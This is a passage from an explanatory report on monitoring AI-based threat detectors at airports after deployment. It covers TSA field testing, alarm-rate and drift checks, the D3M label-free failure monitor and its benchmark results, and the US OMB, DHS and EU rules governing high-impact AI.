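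In February 2026 TSA told GAO that it had carried out a plan for testing the image quality of body scanners in the field and a plan for measuring how the performance of computed tomography machines declines. GAO still has to assess the results, and it wants TSA to show that the image-quality test assesses detection. TSA used a similar substitute for testing detection with its air cargo scanner and did not validate it. More than six years after GAO's report, there is no public confirmation that fielded body scanners meet their detection requirements.

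Checking fielded machines is hard for TSA because it can't test with live explosives in airports and can't easily move large machines to a laboratory. But a review every two to three years is too slow to be the only check, because a fault that appeared at a random time would last more than a year, on average, before the next review.

### Monitoring step by step

Each day, staff should scan a fixed set of test items and compare the model's outputs with those from the day of installation. If the output for the same replica gun falls over time, the sensor may be failing, and staff can catch the problem before the output drops below the alarm threshold. The set should include difficult items, since a model may still detect an obvious gun long after it has begun to miss small ones.

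The agency should also monitor the alarm rate and set both a lower and an upper limit for it. At a checkpoint with 2,000 passengers a day and a normal alarm rate of 5%, chance alone would rarely take the daily rate outside 3.5% to 6.5%. The rate varies more than that in real traffic, so the agency should use trial data to set the final limits. A sudden fall in alarms could mean that the scanner's images no longer contain the information the model needs.

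Drift statistics measure how much the data have changed since the trial. They can track the scans, for example their brightness or noise, or the model's scores. A common one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, compares the share of scores below each possible value during the trial and now, then takes the largest difference. With 10,000 scores from each period and no real change, that difference would exceed 1.9 percentage points only about 5% of the time. A test this sensitive may detect a change as ordinary as people wearing winter coats. An alert is therefore a reason to plant more test threats, but it does not prove that the model has become worse.

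The agency should retest the system after any change to the software or sensor. If only the software has changed, staff can run stored scans through both versions and examine every case where the results differ. A new sensor produces different images, so staff need to collect new scans, including scans of threats. The agency should also require manufacturers to report changes to image processing, because these can affect the model's results even if the model itself hasn't changed.

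Finally, the agency needs a written withdrawal rule that names the official who decides, the results that force a decision, and the system that takes over. Ten misses in 50 planted tests could be one such result, because a detector that still met a 95% requirement would be extremely unlikely to miss that many. The old equipment has to remain available, or managers will be reluctant to switch off the new model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a range of responses when the evidence for a system fails, from narrowing its permitted use to withdrawing it and reconsidering past decisions. Screeners can't recheck passengers who have already flown, which is a reason to withdraw a doubtful detector early.

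### Detecting failure without labels

Drift statistics can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, and an agency rarely knows the right answers for ordinary traffic. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with D3M, a method that monitors how often slightly different versions of a model disagree.

The builders first train the model with a final layer that holds a range of plausible settings instead of one fixed set. They can then draw many versions of the model from that range. Next, they take random batches of familiar data and record, for each batch, the disagreement rate of whichever version differs most from the main model:

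φ = largest value, over all versions, of (cases where the version and the main model differ ÷ cases in the batch)

In use, the monitor calculates φ for each new batch and raises an alert if φ exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values. The versions should disagree more often on unfamiliar cases, because the training data do less to determine the answer there.

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other monitors on three kinds of data known to make models worse, with each monitor set to a false alert rate of 10%. These are the shares of 50-case batches that raised an alert:

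| Monitor | What it checks | New CIFAR-10 images | Tissue images from other hospitals | Heart patients from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | Disagreement | 74% | 99% | 69% |
| Detectron | Disagreement, with retraining | 83% | 96% | 82% |
| Black Box Shift Detection | Outputs | 12% | 87% | 46% |
| Deep Kernel MMD | Inputs | 5% | 69% | 27% |

On the CIFAR-10 images from the replication described earlier, the input and output monitors raised alerts about as often as they would have by chance. Detectron did better than D3M on two of the three datasets, but it needs the original training data and has to adjust a model during monitoring.

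D3M also raised few unnecessary alerts on hospital records, where a model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years. A model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was less accurate on other age groups, and D3M detected the change.

The results were noisy on small batches. On the heart data, D3M's 69% result had a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs. D3M's mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change, and a badly chosen setting can make it raise alerts constantly. At a 10% false alert rate, 440 airports would get about 44 false alerts each time they all ran a check.

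D3M has a more basic limit at a checkpoint, where nearly every batch contains only harmless travellers. It could detect a change in the travellers, but not that the model had begun to miss a new explosive that nobody in the batch was carrying. Even if a threat were present, all the versions might classify it as harmless with high confidence, especially if an attacker had designed it to look ordinary. Adding D3M to a contest winner would also mean training a new final layer, and the agency would have to test the resulting model again. D3M is useful as an early warning, but the agency still needs to test the model with planted threats.

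### What US rules require

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets minimum practices for US agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The memorandum classifies weapon detection in law enforcement as high-impact by default. An airport detector would probably qualify too, because its output affects public safety. Under an earlier OMB rule, DHS's safety-impacting category included software that finds suspected contraband in suitcases, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

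OMB requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment in ways that reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency must also write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not work on the system, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system for changes in performance or use, "where feasible", and train the people who operate it. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

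The memorandum excludes AI in national security systems. It also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The pilot exemption makes sense for a shadow trial, but a live pilot can affect real searches, and OMB sets no maximum length. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and, where law and policy allow, publish a summary.

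A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 goes further, letting the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that such waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. The waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting and yearly certification should continue to apply to high-impact systems, although the official who grants a waiver also recertifies it.

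An agency can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a tool isn't high-impact. Froude (2026) argues in an opinion article, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, that DHS has done this on the grounds that a person reviews the AI's output. Under OMB's text, AI can count as high-impact with or without human oversight. The human-review argument is especially weak for a body scanner, because officers check the people it flags but not the people it clears.

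### What EU rules will require

The EU's AI Act places similar duties on "high-risk" systems. Mukundan and colleagues summarise these duties as risk management, testing, data quality, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026). A weapons detector used by police could fall in the stand-alone group. Airport scanners are a less simple case because aviation security equipment also has its own EU approval rules.

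### Would these rules catch the earlier failures?

An agency that follows the US rules would probably catch a model that fails visibly. The winning entry in the ASVspoof 5 speech contest accepted every recording as genuine at the organisers' threshold, and even a basic test before deployment would have exposed that. Monitoring should also reveal when a model produces many false alarms at a new site.

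They are less likely to catch leakage or a model tuned to its test. OMB encourages agencies to check whether purchased AI has overfitted to known test data, but does not require it. If an agency can't access a model, OMB lets it send evaluation data to the vendor and collect the results, but this would ruin a sealed test set by revealing it to the vendor. EU requirements for testing and data quality address some of the same problems, though a test on randomly split data could still miss a flaw in how the data were collected.

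The biggest gap in OMB's minimum practices is in testing for missed threats. OMB lists deliberate evasion among the risks of AI, but the practices don't require agencies to test with planted threats or a red team. Each agency also decides what level of performance is appropriate, so it could field a detector that finds 60% of weapons and still comply if an official signed to accept the risk.

For airports, TSA's classified standards set the required detection and false alarm rates. Officials told GAO in 2019 that they were not required to ensure that machines kept meeting those standards in the field. OMB now requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI, which partly fills that gap. An agency without such standards would have to set its own rates before the trial began.
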